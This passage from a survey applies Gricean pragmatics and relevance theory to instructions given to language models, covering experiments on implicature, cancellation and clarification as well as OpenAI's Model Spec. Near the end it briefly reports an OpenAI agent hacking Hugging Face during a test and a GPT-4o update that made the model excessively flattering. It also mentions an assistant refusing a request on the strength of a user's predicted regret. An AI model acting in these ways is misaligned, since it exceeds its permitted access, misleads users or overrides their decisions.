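The model generated the alternatives reliably, and people rated its descriptions as no less natural than matching handwritten ones. It was less reliable at judging which of two phrases is simpler, and Tsvilodub and colleagues had to tune the wording of that prompt.

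### Searching for broken maxims

Their most ambitious program follows Grice's account of flouting. The language model first judges whether the speaker has broken each of nine expectations based on the maxims. The program selects the most plausible violation, and the model uses it to generate four possible meanings for the speaker's words. The program then matches these meanings to the answer choices and picks the choice matched most often.

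The test used 120 new questions built from 24 stories, plus 20 stories about broken maxims from the same source as PRAGMEGA. Sato and colleagues counted 95 questions about broken maxims, so many of their questions may repeat a story with the answers in a different order. If so, small differences in results between their prompts are less reliable than they would be with 520 distinct questions.

To find out what the maxims contributed, Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced them with more intuitive expectations in one version and with irrelevant sentences that shared only a keyword with the maxims in another. A third version skipped the check and went straight to suggesting interpretations. They ran everything with GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. The table converts their pooled estimates into odds (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones), compared with asking the model once.

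| What the program checked | Example | Odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grice's maxims | The answer is relevant in context | 2.1 times as high |
| Intuitive expectations | The answer conveys enough to answer the question | 1.8 times |
| Irrelevant sentences | The answer is relevant to building a house | 1.7 times |
| Nothing | | 1.8 times |

Most of the gain came from writing down several possible meanings before choosing one. A model that was right half the time when asked once would be right 64% of the time if it did this without any check, and about 68% of the time if it used the maxims. The difference between the two was statistically credible. The versions with Grice's maxims and with intuitive expectations matched the pattern of people's answers about equally well. The gains came mainly from the two weaker models, and GPT-4o benefited little from any version.

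GPT-3.5-turbo did this check badly. Tsvilodub and colleagues asked 91 people whether speakers in the stories had broken particular expectations, and compared their answers with the model's. People mostly saw no violation, but the model reported one almost every time, even for straightforward answers written to break no expectations. An assistant with the same habit might judge "Put the butter and the cheese in the fridge" to be too short, too long and unclear, and look for a hidden meaning behind each supposed violation.

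Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, also had a model look for broken maxims, but in orders. Their agent, which ran on GPT-4, helped a human player in a grid game where gems lie behind locked doors. It sorted the player's unclear orders by the maxim they supposedly broke:

| Fault | Maxim | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
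| Incomplete | Quantity | "Can you pass me the red keys?", without saying how many | Work out the rest and act |
| Invalid | Quality | "Can you get the green key?", when there isn't one | Ask |
| Irrelevant | Relation | "Can you dance?" | Ask |
| Ambiguous | Manner | "Unlock a red door", when there are two identical ones | Ask |

Saad and colleagues compared agents with and without these norms on 25 grids and 55 instructions, 20 of them clear. The agent with the norms had a task accuracy of 95.27%, compared with 74.73% for the agent without them. Its replies were also shorter, at about 228 characters compared with 401. In one case, two red doors stood in front of a gem, and the agent with the norms fetched two red keys while the other fetched one.

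This is a big difference, but there are several reasons to discount it. The lead author did the scoring and could easily tell the two kinds of output apart, because one includes a line naming the violation. Both prompts also contained relevance theory and step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of either. The prompt with norms had a section describing them, an extra step in which the model looked for a fault in the order, and the name of the fault in each of 14 worked examples. A prompt that asked "Is anything missing or wrong in this instruction?" and labelled the examples in plain English might have done equally well.

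In one of the two errors shown for the agent without norms, the agent was asked for the red key and suggested using it on a door that another door blocked. This mistake has nothing to do with conversation. The agent with the norms found no violation in the request and chose the right door. Since it found no violation, checking the request against the norms probably helped by making the model examine the grid again.

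Saad and colleagues treat a "norm violation" as a defect in the order, whereas for Grice an apparent violation prompts the hearer to look for an implicature. A hearer told to "unlock a red door" when there are two identical ones could conclude that the speaker doesn't mind which, because she would otherwise have said. Saad and colleagues' agent is supposed to ask which door, which may be safer but doesn't come from deriving an implicature. The agent inferred two red keys from the doors in front of the gem, which looks more like Allen and Perrault's reasoning about a traveller's plan.

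The agent classified 52 of the 55 instructions correctly. The other three were clear orders that it marked as incomplete.

### Taking building instructions from other models

When the speakers and hearers are all language models, experimenters can vary the theory given to one side only. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) does this with a text-only, simulated Lego task. Three "directors" each know what one side of a finished structure looks like. They instruct a "builder", which doesn't know what the structure looks like. The builder has 20 turns, and in each it follows one director's instruction and can place or remove one block.

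The builder, GPT-4.1-mini, received one of three prompts. The default prompt contained no advice on interpretation. The literal prompt included the words "Read each director's message at face value", and the pragmatic prompt listed questions about how well each message fitted Grice's maxims. In half the conditions, the builder could also use a tool that estimated how far each instruction would advance the structure.

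Each figure is the percentage of the structure that was correct at the end minus the percentage that was correct at the start, averaged over 40 games.

| Builder's prompt | Tool | Directors: GPT-4.1-mini | Directors: GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Yes | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| Literal | Yes | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Pragmatic | Yes | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Default | No | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Literal | No | 2.3 | 4.5 |
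| Pragmatic | No | −0.1 | 4.7 |

Of the eight comparisons with the default, only the pragmatic prompt with the tool and the older directors came close to statistical significance (p ≈ 0.05), and one such result in eight could easily be due to chance. Without the tool, the same prompt left the structure no better than at the start. The tool helped much more reliably than the prompt did. Questions about the maxims seem to be useful, if at all, when the builder can also check where each instruction would lead.

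When GPT-5.4-mini played the directors, the pragmatic prompt made no detectable difference (p ≈ 0.74). VanderHoeven and colleagues suggest that this newer model already writes instructions that a literal-minded builder can follow. Pragmatic prompts may help stronger models less, which would fit the small gains for GPT-4o in Tsvilodub and colleagues' programs, although GPT-4o did improve in Sato and colleagues' test.

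All of these gains are small compared with the improvement possible on this task. A single builder that could see every side and choose from three legal moves at each step gained more than 60 points.

Like Saad and colleagues, VanderHoeven and colleagues use the maxims as a standard for good instructions. They define a fully "actionable" instruction, which requires no inference, as one that is true to the director's view, adds something new, and covers everything in that view that the builder hasn't yet built.

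The maxims did help to locate failures when used as a standard. Builders made more failed moves when they followed instructions from a director whose own side was already complete. Giving two instructions at once, which should break Manner, made almost no difference. Long-winded messages from one small model were associated with worse results for the GPT-4.1-mini builder, but not reliably for GPT-5.4-mini.

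### Replying to a hint

Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, asked whether users prefer a model's replies when the prompt helps it interpret their hints. They wrote 30 messages of three kinds: hints at a wish for information, expressions of feeling, and veiled requests for guidance, such as "I don't know how to start this assignment". In one condition the prompt included a short definition of the kind of message the model was answering, and in the other it didn't.

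The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-small. Eighty-four people rated the replies from 1 to 5, and on average they scored relevance and quality higher when the prompt included the definition. For veiled requests, the gain was about a quarter of a point for relevance and 0.4 for quality. The benefit didn't differ reliably between models or kinds of message.

A second group of 29 people compared replies side by side and chose the informed one 67.6% of the time. Hota and Jokinen used ten pairs, drawn at random from those whose ratings in the earlier study had differed by more than two points, so the result is weak evidence of how often people would prefer such replies in general.

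Neither result shows that a theory helps a model work out the hint, because the prompt supplied the answer. The study is better evidence that users value replies that get the implication right. In a separate experiment, Hota and Jokinen had models sort the 30 messages into the three kinds themselves, and compared their answers with the most common choice among 51 people. GPT-4o agreed on 26 messages, but GPT-3.5 agreed on only 10, the number expected from guessing. A system that relied on GPT-3.5 to identify the hint would usually have shaped its reply around the wrong one.

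## Taking back or insisting on what an instruction implies

A speaker may see that her hearer has read too much or too little into her words. "Move some of the boxes," for example, implies that some should stay. She can remove that implication by adding that she doesn't mind if they all go, which is called cancellation, or state it outright by adding that at least four must stay, which is called reinforcement. A change of context can also cancel an implication.

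Grice used cancellation to test for conversational implicatures. An implicature that *p* is explicitly cancellable if the speaker can acceptably add "but not *p*" or "I do not mean to imply that *p*". It is contextually cancellable if the same words would not carry it in some other situation.

"Move some of the boxes" passes both tests. When two people are clearing a path to a door, the instruction doesn't imply that any box must stay. The speaker can also say, "Move some of the boxes, but I don't mean that any have to stay."

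### "In fact, all of them"

A speaker who says "Move some of the boxes, in fact all of them" gives a new, stronger order, which leaves no room for the implication "not all." If she were only cancelling that implication, the hearer could move any number from one to ten, but she will complain if he stops at six. The first order still stands, since anyone who moves all ten boxes has also moved some.

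Different additions to "Move some of the boxes" change what the hearer may do in different ways:

| Addition | Numbers that comply | Is there still an implication that some should stay? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 10 | Possibly |
| "all of them if you like" | 1 to 10 | No |
| "in fact all of them" | 10 | No |
| "you needn't move them all" | 1 to 10 | Possibly |
| "but not all of them" | 1 to 9 | It is now part of the order |

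The last two additions each reinforce a conclusion the hearer can draw from "some". "You needn't move them all" states the weaker one, that the speaker isn't asking for all ten. "But not all of them" states the stronger one, that she wants at least one left, so moving all ten after hearing it is plainly disobedience.

Cancellation is a less reliable test of implicature for commands than for statements, because a speaker can take back an order as well as its implications. Someone who says "The boxes are in the hall. No, they aren't" admits that she was wrong, but someone who says "Move the boxes. No, leave them" may only have changed her mind. A better test is whether the hearer can follow both parts at once. He can follow "Move some of the boxes. You may move them all," but not "Move the boxes. Leave them where they are."

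Timing also matters more with instructions. Suppose she tells him to carry some of the ten boxes to the van, and he has carried six and stopped when she calls, "In fact, all of them." He complied with the order as it stood, so he has done nothing wrong, though he now has four more boxes to carry. If he had concluded that she wanted some left behind, he may have been right at the time, because she may have only just noticed that the van is bigger than she thought. Or she may have wanted all ten from the start.

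Taking back an implication is worse when the listener has already acted on it and can't undo what he did. If a manager tells her assistant, "Don't delete all the logs," he may infer that he can delete some. If he deletes three and she then adds, "In fact, don't delete any," he can stop, but he may not be able to restore the three. He hasn't disobeyed her original order, and she could have said "any" to begin with. Marcu and Hirst's program could withdraw an inference two sentences later because nobody had acted on it. A person carrying out orders may already have acted, so he has a reason to do the reversible part of a job first.

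### A denial that makes the request stronger

The philosopher Matthew Weiner argued in 2006 that some implicatures can't be explicitly cancelled. In his example, Alice, who is able-bodied, is sprawled across two seats on a crowded train while Sarah stands. Sarah says she is curious whether Alice is physically capable of freeing up a seat, which implies that Alice should move. If Sarah adds, "Not that you should make room, I'm just curious," her words have the form of a cancellation, but she is making the same demand more rudely. Adding "I mean it" would sound just as sarcastic.

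Blome-Tillmann (2008), in *Conversational implicature and the cancellability test*, accepts that Sarah's cancellation fails but thinks a weaker version of Grice's test still holds. He offers two cases set on spaceships. In one, a beam has pinned Alice across the command chairs, and the crew need to reach a control panel there. Sarah, advising them by radio, says the same sentence and means it literally. In the other, Sarah says it while secretly testing whether a beam is strong enough to stop Alice moving. Alice, baffled, asks why she should make room, and Sarah apologises, says she didn't mean to imply that, and explains the test. This time the cancellation works, so Blome-Tillmann requires only that a conversational implicature be explicitly cancellable in some context where it arises, not necessarily the speaker's own.

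Others have defended the test differently. *Conversational Implicatures Are Still Cancellable* argues that Weiner's cases show only that an implicature remains if the speaker doesn't intend to cancel it. *Infelicitous Cancellation* (2015) argues that a cancellation can succeed even if the result sounds odd.

The weaker test may be enough to classify implicatures, but it doesn't help a hearer decide whether this denial is sincere. Weiner's example matters for commands because Sarah is making an indirect request. Suppose the manager who would "be happier if those files weren't here on Monday" adds, "I'm not telling you to shred them." She may be withdrawing the hint, or she may still want the files shredded and be saying this so that she can quote it later.

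In the secret test case, the denial works because Sarah gives Alice another reason for the original remark. The manager could do the same by saying that she wants the files in the archive before Monday's inspection. She could also say, "Keep the files," which her assistant can follow without guessing her motives.

### Cancelling or clarifying what the speaker said

Carston holds that speakers can cancel anything a hearer has to infer, including the inferred parts of an explicature. Burton-Roberts (2010), in *Cancellation and Intention*, denies this. In one of his examples, Ann says, "That fellow's playing is lamentable," and Bill agrees, thinking she means the cellist. "Not the cellist," she says, "the trombonist!" Ann is clarifying what she meant all along. She can't be cancelling an explicature, because she never told Bill that the cellist played badly.

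He supports this with examples in which a speaker tries to cancel content she did intend. "I haven't had breakfast, but I have had breakfast today" sounds contradictory, although the hearer has to infer "today" in the first clause from the context.

The manager's instruction to clean up the project folder before the demo gives mixed results on this test. "Clean up the folder before the demo, but it can be a mess again by then" makes little sense, so keeping it tidy until the demo seems to be part of what she ordered. "Clean up the folder, even if we lose drafts we need" is reckless but consistent, which suggests that keeping the drafts was only implied. A relevance theorist can answer that a hearer interprets the sentence as a whole, so the added words gave the order a different explicature from the start.

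Burton-Roberts then applies his argument to implicatures. On Grice's account, a speaker intends what she implicates, and she can't undo an intention she has already acted on. He concludes that speakers can cancel only generalized implicatures, because a word like "some" can suggest "not all" whether or not the speaker intends it. Particularized implicatures depend on what she evidently meant. In an example he takes from Wilson and Sperber, Max asks Ann whether she ever speaks to Charles, and she replies, "I never speak to plagiarists." She can't then add that she isn't suggesting Charles is a plagiarist.

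He also notes that a number is easier to revise when someone else chose it. "Yes, and in fact I have four" is a natural answer to "Do you have three children?", but "Three, and in fact I have four" is an odd one to "How many children do you have?" Orders seem to work the same way. If a guest asks "Shall I bring three chairs?", the host can answer "Yes, in fact bring four." But if the guest asks how many chairs to bring and the host replies "Three, in fact four," she sounds as if she has changed her mind. This resembles Rett's finding that a speaker who merely repeats a marked phrase doesn't implicate anything by it.

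On this view, Sarah's apology in the secret test is also a clarification, because she never meant that Alice should move. So the dispute is partly about the word "cancel", but it also affects who made the mistake when an order goes wrong. Suppose the colleague deletes the forty drafts and the manager says, "I didn't mean delete them." If she is clarifying, her order was always to keep them and he misread it. If she is cancelling, he followed the order as it stood until she spoke. The clarification view seems right about what she ordered, but he may still not be to blame, because even a careful hearer can misread a badly worded order.

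### Learning that a speaker's implications fail

Hearers can also learn from experience not to rely on what a particular speaker seems to imply. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) used a block-building benchmark, Build What I Mean, to test whether language models learn this.

A model follows 20 instructions from each of two speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. Eight of each speaker's instructions are complete, and 12 leave out a colour or a number. One begins, "Stack three blue blocks in front of the existing blue blocks," and continues, "Then stack two blocks to the left of the tower you just built." A builder would naturally infer that the two blocks should also be blue. Pia always means what a builder would infer, but Lisa does in only four of her 12 incomplete instructions. After each attempt, the model learns whether it built the right structure.

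A correct structure earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The model may ask one question per instruction, which costs 5 points. Suppose a guess has probability *p* of being right. Its expected score is

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10.

Asking and then building correctly earns 10 − 5 = 5 points. Guessing earns 20*p* − 10 points on average, where *p* is the chance that the guess is right, so asking is better when *p* is below 75%. The natural guess is always right with Pia, so a builder who knows this shouldn't ask. With Lisa it is right a third of the time, so guessing loses 3.3 points on average, and the builder should always ask about her incomplete instructions.

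The table gives the average number of questions per session and the percentage of correct structures. The models' points and all figures in the last three rows come from applying the scoring rules to the published averages and the design. The last three rows assume no building errors.

| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | about 184 |
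| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | about 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | about 225 |
| Always makes the natural inference | 0 | 0 | 80% | 240 |
| Asks about every incomplete instruction | 12 | 12 | 100% | 280 |
| Asks only Lisa | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |

All three models, released in 2025, would have scored lower than an error-free builder who always made the natural inference and never asked anything. Gemini built far more structures correctly than GPT-5.1 but would have finished behind it, because it lost nearly 60 points by asking Pia unnecessary questions.

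In a separate experiment, the models could not ask questions and instead rated from 1 to 4 how sure they were of each structure. For incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's average rating was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini's was 0.28 lower, and Claude's was 0.1 lower. For complete instructions, the speaker made no difference to the ratings. GPT-5.1's ratings therefore reflected Lisa's unreliability the most, even though it never asked her a question when it could.

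When asked afterwards to compare the speakers, the models tended to say that Lisa had left out more information. She had left out exactly as much as Pia. The difference was that a hearer would usually not infer what Lisa left out.

The results on questions come from a small sample. The models asked 168 questions, which implies four sessions each, so GPT-5.1's average of 0.25 is a single question. In a pilot where questions were free, models asked about almost every incomplete instruction, so how often they ask also depends on the price.

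For comparison, Bila and colleagues used people from an earlier study with the same instructions. The 40 people who asked at least one question, half of the total, asked on 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's, or about 7.4 and 5.5 questions per person, although nobody answered them. People adapted to the speaker more than the models did, but the comparison is loose because it leaves out everyone who never asked, and people lost no points for asking. Their difference of two questions is also not enormously larger than Claude's difference of one.

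*2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction* (Whitten, Chen and Baddam, 2026) derives the same 75% threshold and adjusts it for the chance that an answer is wrong. If the builder gets the structure right with probability *q* after asking, asking is worthwhile only when *p*, the probability that a guess is right, is below *q* − 25%. The language model that answers questions in the benchmark sees the target structure but not the instruction. Whitten and colleagues found that it answered vague questions such as "How many blocks should be in the stack?" wrongly 23% of the time. At that rate, asking is worthwhile only if a guess is less than about 52% likely to be right. Their program asks about a stack by its colour so that the answering model can identify it.

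Their program built 94.6% of structures correctly, and 76.7% when it couldn't ask questions. It asks whenever a number is missing, because its guesses are right only about 65% of the time. Its guesses are probably right much more often for Pia than for Lisa. Under the original design, the natural guess is right for all of Pia's incomplete instructions and a third of Lisa's, which averages 67%.

### Giving up an inference after a follow-up remark

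*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tests how further words cancel an implication. Its dataset, ImplicatureX, contains 271 statements, each with an implication and a later remark that weakens or removes it. In one example, a speaker says that some places "really nail them for tax," suggesting that not all do, and then adds, "I think they all do that now." In a subtler example from a recorded conversation, "We're close to the golf course" suggests that the family plays there, until the speaker adds that the house is taking up their time.

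The models judged whether the implied claim was true, with and without the later remark. A model recognised an implicature if it judged the claim more likely true than false, and recognised a cancellation if the later remark lowered the claim's probability. Ninety people rated the same claims on a seven-point scale. Each model figure below is the best result from any of the largest models in its group, so different rows may come from different models.

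| Kind of implication | Items | Recognised it: people | Recognised it: best large model | Also gave it up: people | Also gave it up: best large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" implying "not all" | 46 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Causal links in news articles | 31 | 90% | 94% | 90% | 87% |
| Short invented conversations | 144 | 91% | 81% | 90% | 76% |
| Recorded telephone conversations | 50 | 78% | 60% | 72% | 40% |

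Models matched people at recognising that "some" implies "not all", but did much worse on natural conversation. Their success with "some" may have little to do with the conversation, because two large models accepted every "not all" claim without seeing what the speaker had said. Size doesn't fully explain the gap, because the smaller Qwen 3 4B matched people's 78% on the telephone conversations. However, it both recognised the implication and gave it up in only 48% of those conversations.

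Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also replaced the later remarks with explicit denials. For sentences with "some", the denials used phrases like "in fact" followed by "all". In the conversations, the speaker said, "I don't mean to imply that." Models usually recognised cancellations more often when they were explicit. On the telephone conversations, Llama 3.3 70B recognised 84% of them, up from 60% with the original remarks, and GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode on recognised 50%, up from 36%.

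GPT-5.4's low score is partly due to the scoring method. The researchers estimated its probabilities from ten answers per question, so if it had already answered "false" all ten times, no later remark could lower the estimate. This may have happened often, since it recognised only 44% of these implications to begin with.

Their test of reinforcement, where a later remark supports the implication, has a similar problem. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 raised its estimate of "not all" in only 46% of the "some" cases, but a model already certain can't become more certain. They published no human figures for this test.

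People also found some implications harder to give up than others. In the telephone conversations, the more likely people thought an implication was at first, the more likely they still thought it after the cancelling remark (a correlation of 0.63). This fits Burton-Roberts' view that the more obvious a speaker's intention is, the harder her implication is to cancel. But some of the implied claims may have been plausible whatever the speaker said.

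### Choosing words that revoke or fix an implication

The most reliable way to settle an implication is to state it in the order. In the confidence experiment, every model built more than 95% of structures correctly when the instruction gave both colour and number, whichever speaker gave it. So a speaker who needs exactly six of the ten boxes in the van should say, "Move six boxes and leave the other four." "Move some, but not all, of the boxes" rules out moving ten but still allows nine.

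A speaker can best revoke an implication by saying what the hearer may or must do instead. "Move as many as you like" lets him choose how many boxes to move, while "Move all ten" requires him to move every one. "In fact all of them" makes the number clear, but not whether the speaker is correcting his interpretation or changing her mind. "I don't mean to imply that you should" is riskier, especially after an obvious hint, because he may think she is being sarcastic or avoiding responsibility.

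If the listener may already have started deleting logs, the speaker also has to deal with any that are gone. "Don't delete any more logs, and tell me which ones are gone" does this better than "I didn't mean all of them."

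## What users leave out and what developers tell assistants to do

People looking for help often write very little, though they could prevent many misreadings by spelling out what they want. On a Korean question-and-answer site, one user posts a photo of a metal fitting left on a ceiling after a hook came off and asks, "How do I remove this?" In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected such questions from nine Korean sites and used them to test vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

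In these questions, leaving out a description of the fitting is in keeping with Quantity rather than careless, because anyone who can see the fitting doesn't need one. In relevance theory's terms, the asker has left the reader to complete the explicature by working out what "this" refers to, rather than to infer a hint.

Some askers leave out information because they don't know it or don't know that it matters, so advising them to be more explicit wouldn't help. One, whose dog had torn off a strip of skirting board, wanted to know where to buy the same thing. A good answer had to supply the name so that the asker could search for it. Another didn't understand why a red line appeared when they defined a variable in a program. This can happen when the path to the project contains Korean characters, which people have no reason to mention unless they already know that they matter.

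### What the missing details cost

Choi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rewrite every question to include the missing details, and three people checked the results. For example, it rewrote "Are there more besides those 3 baby dragons?" as a question about a particular quest in the game *Genshin Impact*. Models then answered both the original and rewritten questions, and GPT-5 Mini marked each answer against a checklist of one to five points.

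| Model | Score on original questions | Score on rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 | 48.0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 21.2% | 43.0% |

Choi and colleagues say that smaller models benefit most from the rewriting. GPT-5 Nano fits that pattern, but GPT-5 Mini gained the least of the six models they compared, at 7.8 points. Letting GPT-5 search the web raised its score on the original questions by 7.6 points, less than the 9.6 points it gained from the rewriting, since searching is of limited use when a model hasn't worked out what the question is about.

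These gains probably overstate what users could achieve by writing more carefully. The researchers told GPT-5.1 to put information from the picture into the question and let it check names on the web. So when a rewritten question names the game, GPT-5.1 has already done some of the recognition that the other models would otherwise have to do.

We also can't tell from the study how often people leave out something a reader needs. Choi and colleagues started with 86,052 questions and kept 653. They discarded about half as unsafe, too subjective or too dependent on the date, and then 87.6% of the remainder because three older models could already answer them well. Many of those questions may have been just as incomplete, with the models filling the gaps correctly. Since the askers were writing for other people, they may word their questions differently for an assistant.

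Most details missing from a request don't matter, and which ones do depends on its purpose. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the example of a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the second question is probably more useful. They define a question's value as how much the answer is expected to improve the result, and they trained a small model to ask questions with high value. In an experiment with 76 people, users of the trained model matched a reference image more closely than users of the untrained model did, and answered fewer questions. Every question in the block-building game concerned a detail that decided the score, but a user's request leaves out countless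 details, so the assistant also has to choose which ones to ask about.

### Reworking the maxims for assistants

Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Applying the Gricean Maxims to a Human-LLM Interaction Cycle*, asked people what the maxims should mean when one party is a language model. They ran four two-hour workshops with ten participants. Each workshop included a communication expert, an interface designer and someone who used language models at least four times a week. The user had submitted real conversations on tasks such as academic writing or planning a curriculum, and the group went through one turn by turn, suggesting improvements under each maxim. The workshops produced 102 ideas, which two of the researchers sorted into nine recommendations.

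The participants changed every maxim:

- Quantity came to include sparing the user mental effort, for instance by giving a summary first and the details on request.
- Quality came to include earning the user's trust, so that she can see why an answer is accurate as well as getting an accurate one.
- Relation came to cover the whole conversation, including goals that change along the way.
- Manner came to mean putting the answer in the form the user needs, such as bullet points or code.

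Three of these maxims are about how an assistant should write its answers. Only the new version of Relation deals much with how the assistant should interpret what the user writes, and that version is close to Grice's cooperative principle. The new version of Quantity takes account of the hearer's effort, as relevance theory does.

The workshops couldn't have shown that the maxims are the wrong tool, because the researchers taught every participant the maxims at the start and then asked for ideas that fit them. They also showed participants examples from existing systems halfway through the brainstorming. The results are best read as a list of complaints from a few frequent users, mostly about answers that were too long, hard to check or badly laid out for the task.

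### OpenAI's rules for reading instructions

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and issued a new version on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI writes that models need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand what people intend and value. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the new version.

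A year earlier, in the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) already told its models to respect the "explicit wording and underlying intent" of instructions. In one of its examples of a misunderstanding, which resembles the project folder case, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives several newer examples, most of which resemble something in Grice or relevance theory.

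| What OpenAI wants a model to do | Source | Nearest idea in the theories |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for a marketing plan, use the names of the user's three restaurants from earlier conversations | Clubic | Working out what the speaker is referring to |
| Told to clean up a desktop, don't delete everything | OpenAI | Narrowing the meaning of a verb |
| Asked to talk like a realistic pirate, drop the usual rule against swearing | OpenAI | Inferring a permission the speaker didn't state |
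| Told to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, don't invent a death in the family | Clubic | Limiting "any" to the cases the speaker has in mind |

The airline example is the least certain match. Most people who say "by any means" are thinking of phone calls and persistence, and the Americans in the survey about rules limited words like "any" in a similar way. But OpenAI presumably wouldn't want the model to lie even for a user who meant to include lying, so the rule rests on honesty as well as interpretation.

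OpenAI's Model Spec also specifies when an assistant may act on an implication, which neither theory does. It gives each default a level of authority. In the 2025 version, users could override a "guideline" implicitly, through context or their history with the assistant, but could override a "user-level" default only by saying so. The ban on swearing is a guideline, so the pirate request is enough to lift it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the new version keeps this distinction and makes control of side effects a user-level principle. Under that rule, an assistant that is told "I'd be happier if those files weren't here on Monday" shouldn't ignore the damage that shredding the files might do unless the user explicitly tells it to.

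### Where the rules stop short of guessing

The passages thezvi quotes from the new version describe two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users didn't foresee. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces its users' judgement with its own. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for help sending an angry email that he might later regret. The model can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what he will eventually decide as a decision he has already made.

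This takes the model beyond anything Grice called an implicature. The user with the angry email means that he wants it sent. He may regret it later, and a considerate friend might mention that, but it isn't part of what he communicated. The distinction matters for commands because an assistant that counted predicted regret as part of the message could refuse to send the email and claim to be following orders.

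OpenAI draws a similar line around what users have said about themselves. If someone has previously said he is a committed Democrat and now asks about a Supreme Court decision, the model should give him both sides. He may well prefer a partisan account, but he hasn't asked for one. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a case where earlier remarks do count. A model helping someone compare job offers can use a preference she has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, as long as it states the assumption and lets her correct it. Human hearers usually leave such assumptions unstated. A flatmate who brings home the usual milk doesn't mention his assumption about which kind to buy, but he is unlikely to be wrong, and a mistake would waste little money.

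Another of thezvi's examples shows why OpenAI often prefers a question. A user tells the model to order chicken pad thai from somewhere nearby if it costs less than $20. The model can see an old order confirmation in which the user told a restaurant about a severe peanut allergy. By Horn's Q principle, she would have asked for an allergy note if she wanted one. By his R principle, she left it out because it was too obvious to mention. OpenAI wants the model to find a restaurant, mention the allergy and ask whether to add a note before it places the order. It counts ignoring the allergy as a mistake, and also counts adding the note without asking, since the user gave that information to a restaurant and not to the model. (thezvi finds the example odd, because pad thai normally comes with peanuts and someone with that allergy would hardly order it.)

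A later order normally replaces an earlier one from the same person, but a standing instruction can be an exception. Suppose a user has told the model not to let him order sweets on impulse, and then says, "Order me a lava cake." If the later order simply replaced the instruction, the instruction would have been pointless, because it was about orders of exactly this kind. So the model should ask him to confirm before placing the order. If he says he wants the cake even though he told the model not to allow it, the model should order it without asking. Clubic adds that the model shouldn't ask about cupcakes for his child's class either, because the instruction was meant to stop him giving in to a craving.

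The answers to these examples are fairly easy to accept, and thezvi complains that the same is true of too many of the new examples. Several reasons, each sufficient, support the right answer, so neither the model nor the reader learns what to do in difficult cases. Critics made much the same complaint about Grice's maxims.

Anthropic has written a "constitution" for its Claude models. According to thezvi, it emphasizes character and virtue, while the Spec consists of principles and rules of action, and the new version widens that contrast. One advantage of rules is that people giving instructions can find out beforehand whether a hint will be enough. An assistant that relies on good character has to judge that each time, which may serve them better in cases the rule writers didn't foresee.

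### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI's documents are good evidence of what the company wants and which misunderstandings worry it, but poor evidence of what happens when somebody types "clean up my desktop". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and the version from a year earlier carried the same warning. OpenAI also disclosed in 2026 that one of its agents had hacked the company Hugging Face during a test, which CNA describes as an example of models breaking rules while pursuing goals people had set for them.

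*SpecEval* (2025) identifies significant gaps between developers' published specifications and what their models do, giving the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* presented tests that OpenAI developed to measure how closely its models follow the Spec. Such tests can catch a model that deletes the desktop files. Testing whether a model understood a vague request is harder, because someone first has to decide what the user meant.

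Models also differ, and developers adapt their advice to customers accordingly. Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026) records that on 9 July OpenAI added separate guides to its documentation for using, switching to and prompting eight models, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6. The separate prompting guides suggest that the same wording doesn't work equally well on all of them. A company that has spent months refining its instructions for one model may have to refine them again when it switches to another, and the people who use its product probably won't know that a different model is interpreting their requests.
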